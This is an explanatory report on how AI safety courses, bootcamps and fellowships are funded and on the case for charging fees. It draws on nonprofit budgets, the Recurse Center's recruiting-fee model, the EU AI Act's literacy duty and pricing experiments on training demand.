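# Charging fees for AI safety courses and training

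## How AI safety training is paid for, and why most of it is free

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy. Many people in it came from software engineering, mathematics or government, and mostly nonprofit organizations now train them. Bringing people into a field and training them is called field-building. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs field-building workshops, competitions and fellowships, and its *Field Building Projects* lists "lowering barriers to entry" as one of the aims.

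AI safety training comes mainly as courses, bootcamps and fellowships. Courses are short or part-time, often online, and combine reading with group discussion. A typical example is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Each session involves two to three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video call with about eight peers and an expert. Bootcamps are full-time and in person. At the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), about 30 people spend four or five weeks in London doing machine learning exercises, often in pairs, and finish with a small research project. Fellowships are more like temporary jobs. Fellows do research under a mentor for two or three months and usually receive a stipend. AI Safety Camp is somewhere between a course and a fellowship. Participants work online in teams for three months on a project proposed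 by a more experienced project lead.

### From donor to participant

AI safety training is funded almost entirely by contributions, which are grants and gifts for which the giver receives no service in return. A programme can also be funded by fee income, also called earned income, which an organization receives in exchange for a course or a related service.

Usually, a grantmaker or an individual gives money directly to the programme, which spends it on staff, rooms, food and sometimes stipends. For example, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) recommended £114,504, about $140,382, in January 2025 for ML4Good's eight-day residential bootcamps, which it had also supported in May 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *ML4Good*, 2025). ML4Good gives the about 20 participants at each camp free tuition, accommodation and meals (ML4Good, 2026).

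In a late 2023 appeal for donations, AI Safety Camp budgeted $313,000 for a normal edition, more than half of which would go to participants: $185,000 for their stipends, $126,000 for three organizers' salaries over six months, and $2,000 for software. A $58,000 "budget version" would keep the software, pay two organizers for four months, and drop the stipends.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started in 2022, reported in July 2026 that it had trained over 5,000 professionals and raised $35 million. By late November it reported more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. The two headcounts may not be exactly comparable, since one is of professionals and the other of people, but both sets of figures work out at about $7,000 raised per person trained. Some of the money is presumably still unspent, and BlueDot also makes grants to participants, runs an incubator and introduces promising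 people to hiring managers, so $7,000 is not the cost of a place.

The marginal cost of a place is what one more participant, or one more run of a course, adds to spending. The full cost also includes a share of salaries, curriculum development and overheads, and can be much higher. Lens Academy, a nonprofit with an online course on the risks of misaligned superintelligence, aims for a marginal cost under $10 per student by using AI tutors and automating sign-up, scheduling and attendance. But one founder works on it full-time and four other people part-time, and the first cohort had only 20 students. At that size, the full cost per student is far above $10, whoever bears it.

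### What participants pay in 2026

Most organizations state their own prices. ARENA and AI Safety Camp also appear in a November directory, Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which lists only programmes that are free, funded or cover participants' costs. The only fee in the table below comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026*, a five-day school for people who already study or work on cooperation among AI systems and humans.

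| Programme | Length and format | Price, with date | What participants still pay | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | 30 hours online, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Free (November 2026) | Nothing but time | Donors; $71M raised in total |
| ML4Good | 8 days, residential, UK and France | Free, with lodging and meals (summer 2026) | Travel, with some help in cases of need | Open Philanthropy grants in 2024 and 2025 |
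| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, in person, London | Free, with travel, visa expenses, lodging and meals (November 2026) | Lost earnings | No funder named in its 2025 call for applicants |
| Lens Academy | 7 weeks online in its first run | Free (early 2026) | Nothing but time | No funder named in its launch post |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months online | Free (November 2026) | Nothing but time | Individual donors, matched by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
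| Cooperative AI Foundation summer school | 5 days, in person, Canada | £275 or £550, with hotel room and most meals; waivers on request (August 2026) | Travel, visa and most dinners; bursaries exist | Participants' fees and the foundation |

Some programmes pay people to attend. In the summer of 2022, Machine Learning Safety Scholars offered undergraduates $4,500 for completing a nine-week remote course, an amount the organizers compared with the pay for undergraduate research roles. They expected students to work 30 to 40 hours a week, so the stipend came to between $12.50 and about $17 an hour. It paid students for their time and attention, and for much of the course they followed lectures that MIT and other universities had already put online.

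Fellowships pay more. MATS, the best known, offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks in autumn 2026, plus housing, meals and travel, and LASR Labs offered £11,000 for 13 weeks in summer 2026. For winter 2027, ERA offers £10,000 for ten weeks in Cambridge, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays £12,000 in salary. Fellows produce research, though, so part of this money is wages.

Attending a free course can still cost money. ML4Good participants buy their own train or plane tickets. ARENA covers travel, but in 2025 it ruled out stipends, so anyone who left a job to attend gave up about a month's pay. For a software engineer, that is probably more than any bootcamp would charge.

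The Cooperative AI Foundation charges students and independent researchers £275, and faculty and other working professionals £550. These fees are well below a commercial price. Students pay the equivalent of £55 a day with a hotel room included, which is less than most Canadian hotels charge for the room alone, so the foundation presumably covers most of the cost. It also waives the fee for people whose institution or employer cannot pay, if they provide a letter of support from a supervisor or equivalent.

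Charging is rare, and only one of the ten current programmes named so far does it. Larkin's directory cannot show exactly how rare, because it deliberately leaves out paid programmes, and a count that included commercial courses and camps for school students might differ. There are a few related precedents. *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August* advertised an unconference, a meeting whose participants set the agenda, at "pay what you want", and told participants that the cost price was £10 a day. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills to an overlapping audience, has long charged for its workshops.

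### The case for free courses

The main argument for free training is that most of the benefit goes to people other than the participant. If a course helps an engineer prevent a serious AI accident, everybody benefits, while the engineer also gets a salary, some skills and new acquaintances. An engineer deciding whether to pay for the course will mostly consider those private gains.

A training place is worth providing whenever the most a participant would pay for it, plus the value of their training to everyone else, exceeds the marginal cost of the place. But the participant enrols only if the fee is no higher than the most they would pay. Suppose a place costs $400 to provide, an undecided graduate would pay at most $100 for it, and the public gains $1,000 if the graduate attends. Any fee above $100, including one that covers the cost, keeps the graduate away, and the net gain of $700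 is lost.

The argument depends on *b*, which nobody has measured well. AI Safety Camp commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to assess the camp, and reported a preliminary result in a January 2024 appeal. Arb found that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. A donor who values another researcher at more than that has a good reason to pay for everyone's place. One reader of the appeal objected that the study was not independent, and that researchers' contributions differ so much that counting researchers is not very informative. Both objections seem fair and make *b* uncertain, but they don't show that it is small.

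A second argument for free training is that fees could deter the people programmes want to recruit. ML4Good names early-career researchers and engineers among its best applicants. AI Safety Camp recruits newcomers from places outside the usual hubs, such as India, and defends stipends by arguing that they free young researchers from taking side jobs. Many such people have little money, and many are unsure whether the field suits them. Those who take a course to find out cannot know what it is worth to them until afterwards, but they would have to decide beforehand whether to pay a fee. Pricing experiments could help show how many of them a fee would turn away, but most of these experiments come from other fields.

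A more practical reason is that it is hard to charge for a course when a good, similar one is free. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* teaches BlueDot's curriculum in person, free, over five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. The *Better Futures Fellowship* is free and runs online for nine weeks, and its organizers count more than 1,000 participants over 11 runs of various AI safety courses. ARENA has put its whole curriculum on GitHub. A new provider that wants to charge has to offer something these don't provide for free, such as a mentor's time or the chance to meet the right people.

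Free places are limited, so programmes select among applicants. ARENA has used an application form, a coding assessment and an interview. According to a May 2026 roadmap cited by Larkin, selective full-time research programmes accept 3 to 10 percent of applicants, and part-time remote ones accept closer to 20 percent. For most applicants to these programmes, the price matters less than the chance of getting in. Lens Academy accepts anyone, which it can afford only because each additional student costs it so little.

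The public benefit justifies a subsidy where a fee would keep someone out, but not necessarily a free place for everybody. An engineer whose employer has a training budget will attend as readily for £550 as for free, and the donor's money could then pay for another place. The Cooperative AI Foundation's prices fit this reasoning fairly well, since people with an institution behind them pay and others can ask for the fee to be waived.

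### When the donations run short

Programmes that depend on donations are in trouble when the donations stop, and AI Safety Camp has struggled for funding for years. Some of its grants came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money, and in June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organizers ran the ninth edition as volunteers in early 2024, with 130 participants in 26 projects. They had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but could not pay themselves from it because the fund had earmarked it for stipends. In January 2024 they announced that there would be no tenth edition without funding.

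After running an edition on a reduced budget, AI Safety Camp published a list in 2025 of what different amounts of funding would allow for its eleventh. With $15,000, the organizers could support ten projects without running a full edition. With $40,000, they could run a full edition for 25 projects, on salaries of $30,500 each. With $300,000, they could add stipends and take 40 projects. When AI Safety Camp invited project leads for January 2026, it had no money for stipends. Its appeal for the twelfth edition asked for up to $126,000 to cover basic operations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match gifts until the end of March 2026.

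FTX explains only part of this. The organizers wrote that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant programmes, and that they would not choose research topics to please a funder. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for another grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, was unexcited by nearly all of its research leads and directions and recommended against a grant. Habryka may have been right, but a handful of people at a few funds could decide whether the camp continued, and the participants, many of whom valued it highly, had no financial say.

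A fee is attractive because it gives a programme a second source of money that does not depend on a grantmaker's decision. It need not be enormous. About $450 from each of 130 participants would cover the $58,000 budget version of AI Safety Camp, provided that everyone paid and the price deterred nobody. The camp has not taken this approach. It announced free attendance in Prague in 2018, and when the money ran out it asked its alumni for donations and received some. A flat fee would also conflict with the camp's priorities, since it would have to charge team members in low-income countries, to whom it would rather pay a $1,000 stipend.

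## Choosing who pays: participants, employers or sponsors

Someone other than the participant can pay the fee. The organizations that later hire AI Safety Camp's team members also gain from the training, and some of them have money.

Dennis Young, who studies nonprofit finance, argues that an organization's sources of income should match the benefits it produces. His benefits theory helps to sort out who might pay. An organization can charge for a private benefit, which goes to a particular person or firm, because it can withhold that benefit from anyone who doesn't pay. A public benefit reaches people whether or not they pay, so few of them have a reason to buy it, and gifts or taxes have to cover the cost. Sometimes someone else pays for the beneficiary, as a parent does for a child. In *The nature of benefits and their financing*, a chapter of a 2017 book, Young argues that nonprofits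 raise money more successfully when they understand which benefits they provide. He finds that the theory describes fairly well how existing nonprofits finance themselves, though this doesn't prove that a programme would do better by following it.

### Dividing up one course

An engineer who completes BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course knows more about AI safety, has met other people interested in it, and may find it easier to get a job in the field. If the engineer's employer builds products on language models, it gains somebody who may notice a dangerous failure before a customer does. Everybody else benefits from a slightly lower chance of a serious accident.

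In the earlier example, a place cost $400, the participant would pay $100 for it and the public gained $1,000. Suppose the participant is this engineer and the employer would pay $250. A donor would need to add $50 if the provider could collect from both, compared with $300 if only the engineer paid. But neither has much reason to pay first. The employer may wait to see whether the engineer will pay alone, and both may wait if they know that a donor will make up the difference.

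Employers can also benefit less from the training than it seems. An engineer who has learned to spot dangerous behaviour in a model may ask the company to delay a product. The delay may benefit the public, but the company loses sales, and a manager who expects this might not pay anything for the course.

### Why employers hesitate

Whether an employer would pay $250 also depends on how likely the engineer is to leave. In the early 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished between general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, and specific training, which does so only at the employer that provides it. Learning to examine the inside of a neural network to work out why it produces a given answer is general training, at least among AI companies, while learning one company's procedure for reporting a dangerous model is specific.

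Suppose a general course costs $2,000 and raises an engineer's output by $3,000 a year at any AI company. If the employer pays for the course but doesn't raise the engineer's salary, a competitor can offer $2,500 a year more and still gain $500 a year. The employer can match the offer, which leaves it $500 a year to recover the $2,000, or lose both the engineer and the $2,000. With more competitors, the engineer's raise would approach $3,000 and the employer would recover almost nothing. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, either directly or by accepting lower wages while they learned. Employers would pay for at least part of specific training, because no competitor would bid for it.

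In practice, employers pay for plenty of general training. Changing jobs is inconvenient, and a competitor may not know who has taken a course or how much they learned from it. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the late 1990s that such frictions can let the employer keep enough of the gain to make paying worthwhile. Course providers therefore face a conflict, because participants want a certificate that other companies recognize, but a well-known certificate makes it easier for those companies to poach them. Some employers require staff to repay the fee if they leave within a year or two.

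An employer might plausibly pay for a course that helps people do their present job, but has little reason to pay for one that helps them change careers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school charges professionals £550, a price at which most employers could ignore the risk that the employee will leave. A bootcamp such as ARENA would be harder to justify. A bank that sent an engineer would lose a month of their work, and the bootcamp would prepare them for AI safety jobs that are probably at other organisations.

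### Who signs, and when the money moves

Tuition is the simplest arrangement. The participant usually pays before the first session and bears the loss if the course doesn't lead to a better job. Some employers reimburse tuition afterwards, but the participant still has to find the money first. Under an income share agreement, the participant pays nothing at the start and agrees to pay a percentage of later earnings for a fixed period, usually only while earning above a minimum income. The provider may wait years for its money, and it gets little or nothing from graduates who go into badly paid research.

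Under a training contract, an employer pays a provider to teach its staff. The two sides agree on dates, topics and the number of places, and the provider often invoices part of the fee in advance and the rest after the course. The employer expects its staff to do their present jobs better, or at least wants a record that they attended. One sale can fill a cohort, but a small nonprofit may spend more time finding a buyer than teaching the course.

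A graduate's next employer pays the provider a recruiting fee, but only if it hires the graduate. The provider and the employer agree on terms before any introductions. The employer is paying for a good hire and has no particular interest in what the course cost. This avoids Becker's problem because the company that gains from the engineer's move pays the fee.

Membership suits organizations that have new people to train every year. The organization pays in advance for a year's membership, which covers a set number of places or other services, as universities do with The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches researchers coding and data skills. AI safety has few organizations large enough to need this, apart from the AI companies, some universities and a few government institutes.

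A company or foundation can sponsor places by signing an agreement with the provider and paying before the course, so that participants attend free or receive a grant. The sponsor may want publicity or a chance to meet possible recruits. If it receives no service in return, its payment is a contribution, not fee income. The Recurse Center's *Archive*, a list of posts by a programming retreat in New York, includes several examples. Dropbox, Etsy, Jane Street, Tapad and Tumblr supported the retreat's female programmers in November 2013. A month later Google sponsored more than $150,000 of grants for them, and in 2016 a smaller company, Perka, gave $10,000 for diversity grants. The retreat was already free to attend because the Recurse Center earned recruiting fees.

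### The Recurse Center

The Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, has tested recruiting fees for longer than any AI safety programme has existed in its present form. Participants spend six or 12 weeks in Brooklyn or online, working on projects they choose themselves, without teachers or a curriculum. The founders ran the first retreat in 2011, after their original idea for a job-matching service failed. By July 2026 more than 3,000 people had taken part, according to the chief executive, Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock, in *Thanks HN for 15 years of support*.

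The Recurse Center charges employers 25% of a new hire's first-year salary, excluding bonuses, according to its *Hire curious, self-directed programmers*. Nonprofits pay 20%. On a $150,000 salary, the fee is $37,500, or $30,000 for a nonprofit. It is due on the day the employee starts, and the employer gets a full refund if the hire doesn't work out within 90 days. Employers pay nothing for an intern unless the intern later becomes a full-time employee.

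The Recurse Center assures participants that the fee comes out of the company's recruiting budget and not their salary. Companies are billed this way, but a startup with a fixed amount to spend on a new engineer might still offer a slightly lower salary because of the fee. However, it would probably have paid another recruiter anyway.

A few dozen hires a year can support a small organization. *We're hiring! Join the Recurse Center as a Career Facilitator* (Porter, 2021) advertised a job helping alumni find work, with a salary of $100,000 to $115,000, when the company had seven people. Seven salaries of $110,000 would total $770,000, which about 21 fees of $37,500 would cover. Rent and benefits would be extra. The Recurse Center can also place people who attended years ago, so its pool of possible candidates grows with every retreat. A new course with 20 graduates has no earlier alumni to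 place, and few employers will have heard of it.

The Recurse Center's fees depend on companies hiring programmers. Petacat (2020) reported in *What we've learned from running RC remotely* that hiring dropped suddenly that spring, after nearly a decade in which recruiting had been the center's only source of revenue. The Recurse Center cut its monthly spending by more than 20%, reduced the founders' pay and suspended its living grants of up to $7,000, but kept its whole team employed. Alumni and other members of its community donated more than $300,000 to help it survive. Business turned out better than expected, so it spent the donations on restarting the grants. In March 2022, its job posting *We're hiring a Head of Marketing (US remote)* described the company as profitable for over a decade, with all its revenue coming from employers.

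Another slump began later that year. Bergson-Shilcock told Lee that the market for hiring engineers since late 2022 had been the worst since the company started (*New evidence strongly suggests AI is killing jobs for young programmers*, 2025). He mainly blamed higher interest rates, which had led to layoffs and less venture capital. By November 2024 he thought AI was also partly responsible, because startups that might once have hired three to five people were hiring one or two. Figures from Carta, which keeps share records for startups, fit his account of the early part of the slump. Startups on Carta hired 268,000 people in 2023, down from more than half a million in each of the two previous years (Walker, *Startup hiring cut in half*, 2024). In August 2025 Bergson-Shilcock reported a "big resurgence" and said the recruiting market was back.

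These statements are better evidence about the job market than about the Recurse Center's income, for which the company gave no figures. Its spending cuts in 2020 were partly precautionary, and hiring recovered soon enough that it didn't need the donations for operating costs. Still, recruiting fees have kept a free programme open for 15 years, through at least two bad hiring markets, with donations from its community as a useful reserve in the first.

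Recruiting fees may also be harder to earn from beginners than from experienced engineers. Northeastern University's *Big Tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it* (2026) cites the investment firm SignalFire's finding that entry-level hiring had fallen about 65% since 2019 at 12 large technology companies and about 76% at early-stage startups. Yet those startups hired 7% more engineers overall in 2025 than in 2019, which helps explain how Bergson-Shilcock could see a resurgence while new graduates struggled. The Recurse Center recruits mainly for startups and technology-focused finance firms, and its candidates have up to 30 years of experience. Many AI safety courses, by contrast, recruit students and people early in their careers.

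Cheaper recruiting services also put pressure on the price. Jack & Jill's *Simple Pricing* advertises an AI recruiting service that charges employers 10% of base salary, with a refund if the employee leaves within three months. Elip AI, a startup listed by Y Combinator (2026), also charges 10%. For the engineer on $150,000, that is $15,000 instead of $37,500. The Recurse Center can justify the difference only if knowing a candidate for months or years leads to better hires, which is plausible but hard for a new customer to check.

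An AI safety programme that copied the model would also be limited by where its graduates go. Some start doctorates or independent research, where nobody pays a recruiter. Government departments often hire through open competitions that leave no room for a recruiting fee. An AI safety nonprofit that hired a graduate at $100,000 would owe $20,000 at the Recurse Center's rate, but it would probably pay with grant money, quite possibly from the same donors who fund the training. The fee would reward the programme for placing people but bring very little new money into the field, so most of the new money would have to come from AI companies.

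### AI companies and governments as customers

None of the six programmes in the earlier table names an AI company or a government body as a buyer of places. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* suggests that AI safety programmes could charge students, use income share agreements or charge organizations that recruit from them. Manifund, a nonprofit donation platform funded mostly by a 5% fee, gives Inkhaven, MATS and BlueDot Impact as examples of training programmes, but also notes that most current courses and fellowships are free. MATS pays its fellows, and BlueDot charges its participants nothing. These programmes might find a paying customer, but they don't show that AI companies pay. BlueDot is perhaps the most similar to the Recurse Center, since it already introduces promising people to hiring managers.

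AI companies spend money on developing safety researchers, but they can do so without paying an outside trainer. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and pays the fellows, which lets it assess possible recruits at length. Researchers at several AI companies also mentor MATS fellows. A good mentor's time may be worth more to the programme than a fee, but it doesn't cover expenses such as rent.

Government work is also hard to assess. Manifund lists training officials among the services that AI safety organizations could sell to governments, alongside consulting, software and work on verification. It names METR, Gladstone AI and Equistamp as examples for the whole group, but gives no prices or contract terms. Gladstone AI, a small US company, has given technical briefings on AI to government employees, so there is at least some official interest in this kind of training. However, a briefing for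 officials differs from a place on a public course, and a department would probably want a fixed programme for its own staff.

A new provider should therefore not budget for income from either kind of customer until one has signed a contract. AI companies that pay for a course could also influence what it teaches about them. Manifund advises organizations that want to act as watchdogs over AI companies not to take money from those companies.

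### Training that the law requires

A legal duty to train staff can lead employers to buy courses that, by Becker's argument, few would otherwise pay for. An employer that has to train its staff this year benefits from doing so even if they all leave next year. The most relevant example is Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, on AI literacy, which covers providers (those that develop AI systems or put them on the market) and deployers (those that use them professionally). AI literacy here means the knowledge and skills to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognize its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

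The duty took effect in February 2025 and originally required companies to do what they could to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who operated AI systems for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have left member states to encourage AI literacy instead. Two European Parliament committees resisted this change in March 2026 (law.co.il, *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act*, 2026), and the Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement in May.

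The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has applied since July 27, 2026. AI literacy training remains mandatory, but the standard is lower. According to 9am.works (2026), a company blog that quotes the amended article, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. AI Campus welcomed this change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also describes a relaxed duty that still binds employers.

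Course sellers have a large market here, with undemanding customers. Even a freelancer who drafts client proposals with an AI assistant counts as a deployer, as 9am.works points out. But the core duty doesn't require anyone to hire an outside trainer or obtain a certificate. A company whose staff mostly use a chatbot to write emails could plausibly run a short session itself and keep a record of it. A hospital or bank that uses AI in serious decisions has more reason to buy better training.

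The employer in either case wants staff to use its existing AI systems sensibly. Most AI safety courses cover other subjects, such as how to prevent a future system from escaping human control. An AI safety organization could write a literacy course and spend any surplus on free places in its other courses, but it would be running a second business. It would also depend on a law that the Commission tried to soften much further within a year of it taking effect.

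### Competition from AI companies

AI literacy training also has well-funded competitors. In September 2025 OpenAI announced certifications in AI skills and set a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, with Walmart among its first partners. The plan built on OpenAI Academy, a free platform for learning to use AI. In December 2025 the company began piloting AI Foundations, a certification course taken inside ChatGPT.

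OpenAI can afford to charge little for its courses because some students will go on to use its products or persuade their employers to buy them. An independent provider has to recover its costs from the course and to convince employers that its certificate is worth having when OpenAI offers one too.

Courses from AI companies compete less directly with advanced AI safety training. OpenAI's certifications cover using AI at work, and someone who wants to do alignment research will need much more. But Google DeepMind released a free, short introductory course on the safety of artificial general intelligence in early 2025. It offers recorded talks and exercises, so a paid introduction would need to add something, such as live discussion or feedback. Independence may also be worth paying for, since an employer choosing between AI suppliers has good reason to want a trainer who doesn't work for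 one of them.

### Matching the course to the payer

The matches below are based on who benefits privately from each type of course and whether that person or organization has money. Few AI safety programmes have tried them, so they are starting points for conversations with possible payers.

| Type of course | Likely payer and arrangement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory online course for the public | Donors, with tuition from participants who can afford it | Similar courses are free |
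| Short course for working professionals | The current employer or institution, through tuition or reimbursement | People without a training budget stay away |
| AI literacy training for a company's staff | The current employer, through a training contract | Employers use free courses or train staff themselves |
| Training in one company's own safety procedures | That company, through a training contract | Little of the material is useful to anyone else |
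| Bootcamp for experienced engineers changing careers | The next employer, through a recruiting fee, with donors covering the rest | Hiring slows, or graduates choose work that earns no fee |
| Bootcamp for students and other beginners | Donors, or companies that sponsor places | Sponsors withdraw, and few employers will pay a recruiting fee for beginners |
| Regular training for research institutes | The institutes, through annual membership | There are too few institutes to cover the fixed costs |
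| Course for government officials | A government department, through a training contract | The sale takes a long time and depends on one customer |
| Research fellowship | Donors and research funders, through grants | A few grantmakers decide whether it continues |

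## What a fee does to who enrols and who finishes

A common argument for charging participants is that people finish what they have paid for, and the raw figures seem to support it. In the online courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2016, an average of 7.7% of participants finished, compared with 60% of those on the certificate track, which usually cost money (figures cited in Littenberg-Tobias, Ruiperez Valiente and Reich, *Studying Learner Behavior in Online Courses With Free-Certificate Coupons*, 2020).

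A comparison like this mixes three effects. A fee reduces the number of people who enrol. It also changes who enrols, because keen people and people with money are more likely to pay (the screening effect). And people who have paid may try harder to avoid wasting the money (the sunk-cost effect). The common argument depends on the sunk-cost effect, the only one of the three that changes what people do after they enrol.

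Suppose 100 people would take a free course and 40 of them would finish it. With a fee, 50 enrol and 30 finish. The completion rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the programme has 10 fewer graduates. If those 30 would have finished the free course too, the fee hasn't caused anyone to finish who otherwise wouldn't have.

### Telling the effects apart

To isolate the sunk-cost effect, a researcher has to charge different prices to people who want the course equally. One way is to ask each person the highest price at which they would enrol (their willingness to pay), then set their price at random. People whose stated maximum is at least the random price buy the course at that price, and the others can't buy it. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, after a 1964 paper.

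The method gives people a reason to answer honestly, because their answer affects only whether they buy, not the price. Someone who overstates what the course is worth to them may have to pay more than that, and someone who understates it may miss a price they would have been happy to pay.

Suppose two people would each pay up to $60, and one draws a price of $10 and the other $50. Both enrol. If people who draw $50 attend more classes on average than equally willing people who draw $10, the difference is a sunk-cost effect. To measure screening, the researcher can compare people who drew the same price and check whether those willing to pay $60 attend more than those willing to pay only $15.

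In a second design, people agree to pay a stated price, and then some of them, chosen at random, get a surprise discount. Everyone was willing to pay the original price, so differences in attendance should come from what they actually paid.

### Business training in Jamaica

The most detailed evidence on course prices comes from two experiments with Jamaican entrepreneurs, which Maffioli, McKenzie and Ubfal summarized in *The impact of price on the provision of business training in Jamaica* (2019). The 40-hour course covered business practices and personal initiative. It cost about $150 per firm to provide, or three to five months' profit for the median firm.

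In the first experiment, 457 entrepreneurs went to a demonstration session, where they saw sample material and heard from people who had taken the course. They then stated their willingness to pay, drew a random price and, if they had bought a place, signed a commitment to pay. In the second experiment, another 374 entrepreneurs, who were somewhat wealthier, got a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a random price of zero, $37, $75 or $112. This design shows how many people enrol at each price, but it can't separate screening from sunk costs because nobody states the most they would pay.

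The table shows the results of the first experiment.

| Price | Share of full cost | Paid for the course | Attended at least one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0% | Nothing to pay | 76% |
| J$1,000 (about $7.50) | 5% | 68% | 65% |
| J$5,000 (about $37) | 25% | 40% | 43% |
| J$10,000 (about $75) | 50% | 24% | 29% |
| J$20,000 (about $150) | 100% | 7% | 11% |

At the higher prices more people attended than paid, presumably because some came after paying only part of the fee. Attendance fell by a third when the price doubled from a quarter of the cost to half, and by more than 60% from that level when it doubled again to the full cost. The wealthier entrepreneurs in the second experiment were less sensitive to price. Of these, 90% attended when the course was free, 48% when charged half the cost and 37% when charged three-quarters.

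Higher prices screened out poorer, older and more risk-averse owners, those with smaller businesses and those who expected to gain less from the training. The published paper, *Estimating the Demand for Business Training* (2023), adds that the owners screened out were less educated. Women were no more likely than men to drop out because of the price. So the fee selected for people who expected the course to be useful, as its defenders would hope, but also for people with more money.

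The researchers also offered instalment plans, with three payments, to some randomly chosen entrepreneurs. This didn't raise take-up in either experiment, which suggests that having to pay the whole fee at once was not the main obstacle.

Among people who paid, those charged only J$1,000 attended about seven of the ten classes. Charging J$5,000 or more raised attendance by one or two classes, even after Maffioli and colleagues allowed for willingness to pay. In the World Bank's *Using BDM and TIOLI to measure the demand for business training*, McKenzie and Ubfal report averages of 7.1 classes at the nominal price and 8.1 for people who paid between a quarter and half of the cost.

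This looks like a sunk-cost effect, but it may partly be screening. The organization running the course did not want people carrying large sums to a group session, so payment was due later, and only 46% of the 318 people who had agreed to a price above zero paid in full. Those who went through with a high price were probably keener than the average person who had stated the same willingness to pay. The experiment randomized the price people agreed to, but the attendance figures cover only those who kept the agreement.

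Even taken at face value, the extra class per person doesn't make up for the lower enrolment at the higher price. Out of every 100 entrepreneurs, 68 paid the nominal price and attended 7.1 classes each, or about 480 in total. When the price was a quarter of the course's cost, 40 paid and attended 8.1 classes each, or about 320 in total.

Nobody knows whether the people who attended more also learned more. A follow-up survey found some improvement in business knowledge and practices, but no sign that people who had paid more improved more. Maffioli and colleagues left these results out of the main paper because many people didn't respond and the response rate varied with the price paid, according to the notes to their *Replication Package for Estimating the Demand for Business Training* (2022).

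McKenzie and Ubfal conclude that the best price for such training is probably between zero and the full cost, and that charging about a quarter of the cost achieves much of the improvement in attendance. That is reasonable for a government that wants to fill its courses with owners who will use them. But the best price also depends on how much the government minds losing poorer owners, which the experiment can't determine.

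### Willing to pay, but short of cash

Willingness to pay is a poor measure of what a course is worth to somebody with no money to spare. In *Credit Constraints and Demand for Remedial Education* (2021), Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues studied this in Tanzania, where the nonprofit BRAC ran free study clubs that tutored girls aged 12 to 14 in mathematics and English. BRAC was considering a fee of 3,000 Tanzanian shillings (about $4 at local prices), but worried that this would exclude the girls it most wanted to help.

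Burchardi and colleagues write a household's willingness to pay as

WTP = min(*A*, *V*)

where *V* is the value of the club to the household and *A* is the money it can find after more urgent spending, including anything it can borrow. Suppose two families both value the club at 5,000 shillings, but one can find 8,000 and the other only 2,000. The first would pay 5,000 and the second 2,000. If each then receives 3,200 shillings, the first family's answer stays the same, while the second family's rises to 5,000.

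The experiment did almost exactly this. In 69 villages, families who came to a meeting about the clubs entered a lottery, and half of them won 3,200 shillings, slightly more than the proposed fee. BRAC presented the prize as thanks for answering a survey, and the winners could spend it on anything. The researchers then measured willingness to pay with a variant of the method used in Jamaica.

Families who hadn't won the prize would pay about 3,300 shillings on average, or 7% of a month's spending per person, but 16% would pay nothing and 9% would pay 10,000. Winning the prize raised willingness to pay by 3% among families who had earlier said they could borrow for an important expense, and by 27% among those who could not. Gratitude to BRAC alone would not explain this difference, since it should have affected both groups.

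The earlier reasoning about subsidies treated the most a participant would pay as the private value of a place. That figure can be far too low for someone without savings. A fee then turns away people who would gain as much as those who pay it, and the provider can't tell them apart from people who aren't interested.

The Jamaican result on instalments seems to contradict this, but the Tanzanian families had more money after the lottery, while the Jamaican entrepreneurs would still have owed the full price for a course with uncertain benefits. The sums were also very different. A grant may therefore help a student who can't afford a course much more than a payment plan would.

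Burchardi and colleagues also mention MindSpark, a tutoring programme whose centres had proved highly effective but had to close because too few families were willing or able to pay even a subsidized price.

### Paying and trying harder

*Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2014) reports the cleanest classroom test of the sunk-cost effect. Students at four Dutch universities had signed up for four or five extra tutorials, mostly in statistics or mathematics, at a price of €60 to €75. When they arrived at the first tutorial, ready to pay, each picked a sealed envelope containing a surprise discount: nothing, €10, all but €10, or the full price. The draw was visibly random, so students had no reason to think that a cheaper place meant a worse course.

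Overall, attendance did not fall as the discount grew, as it should have if people work harder because they have paid. Attendance was about six percentage points lower among students who paid nothing than among everyone else, but those who paid only €10 attended at least as often as those who paid the full price. In the published version, *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects* (2016), Ketel and colleagues report no support for a sunk-cost effect on attendance or exam performance in the full sample.

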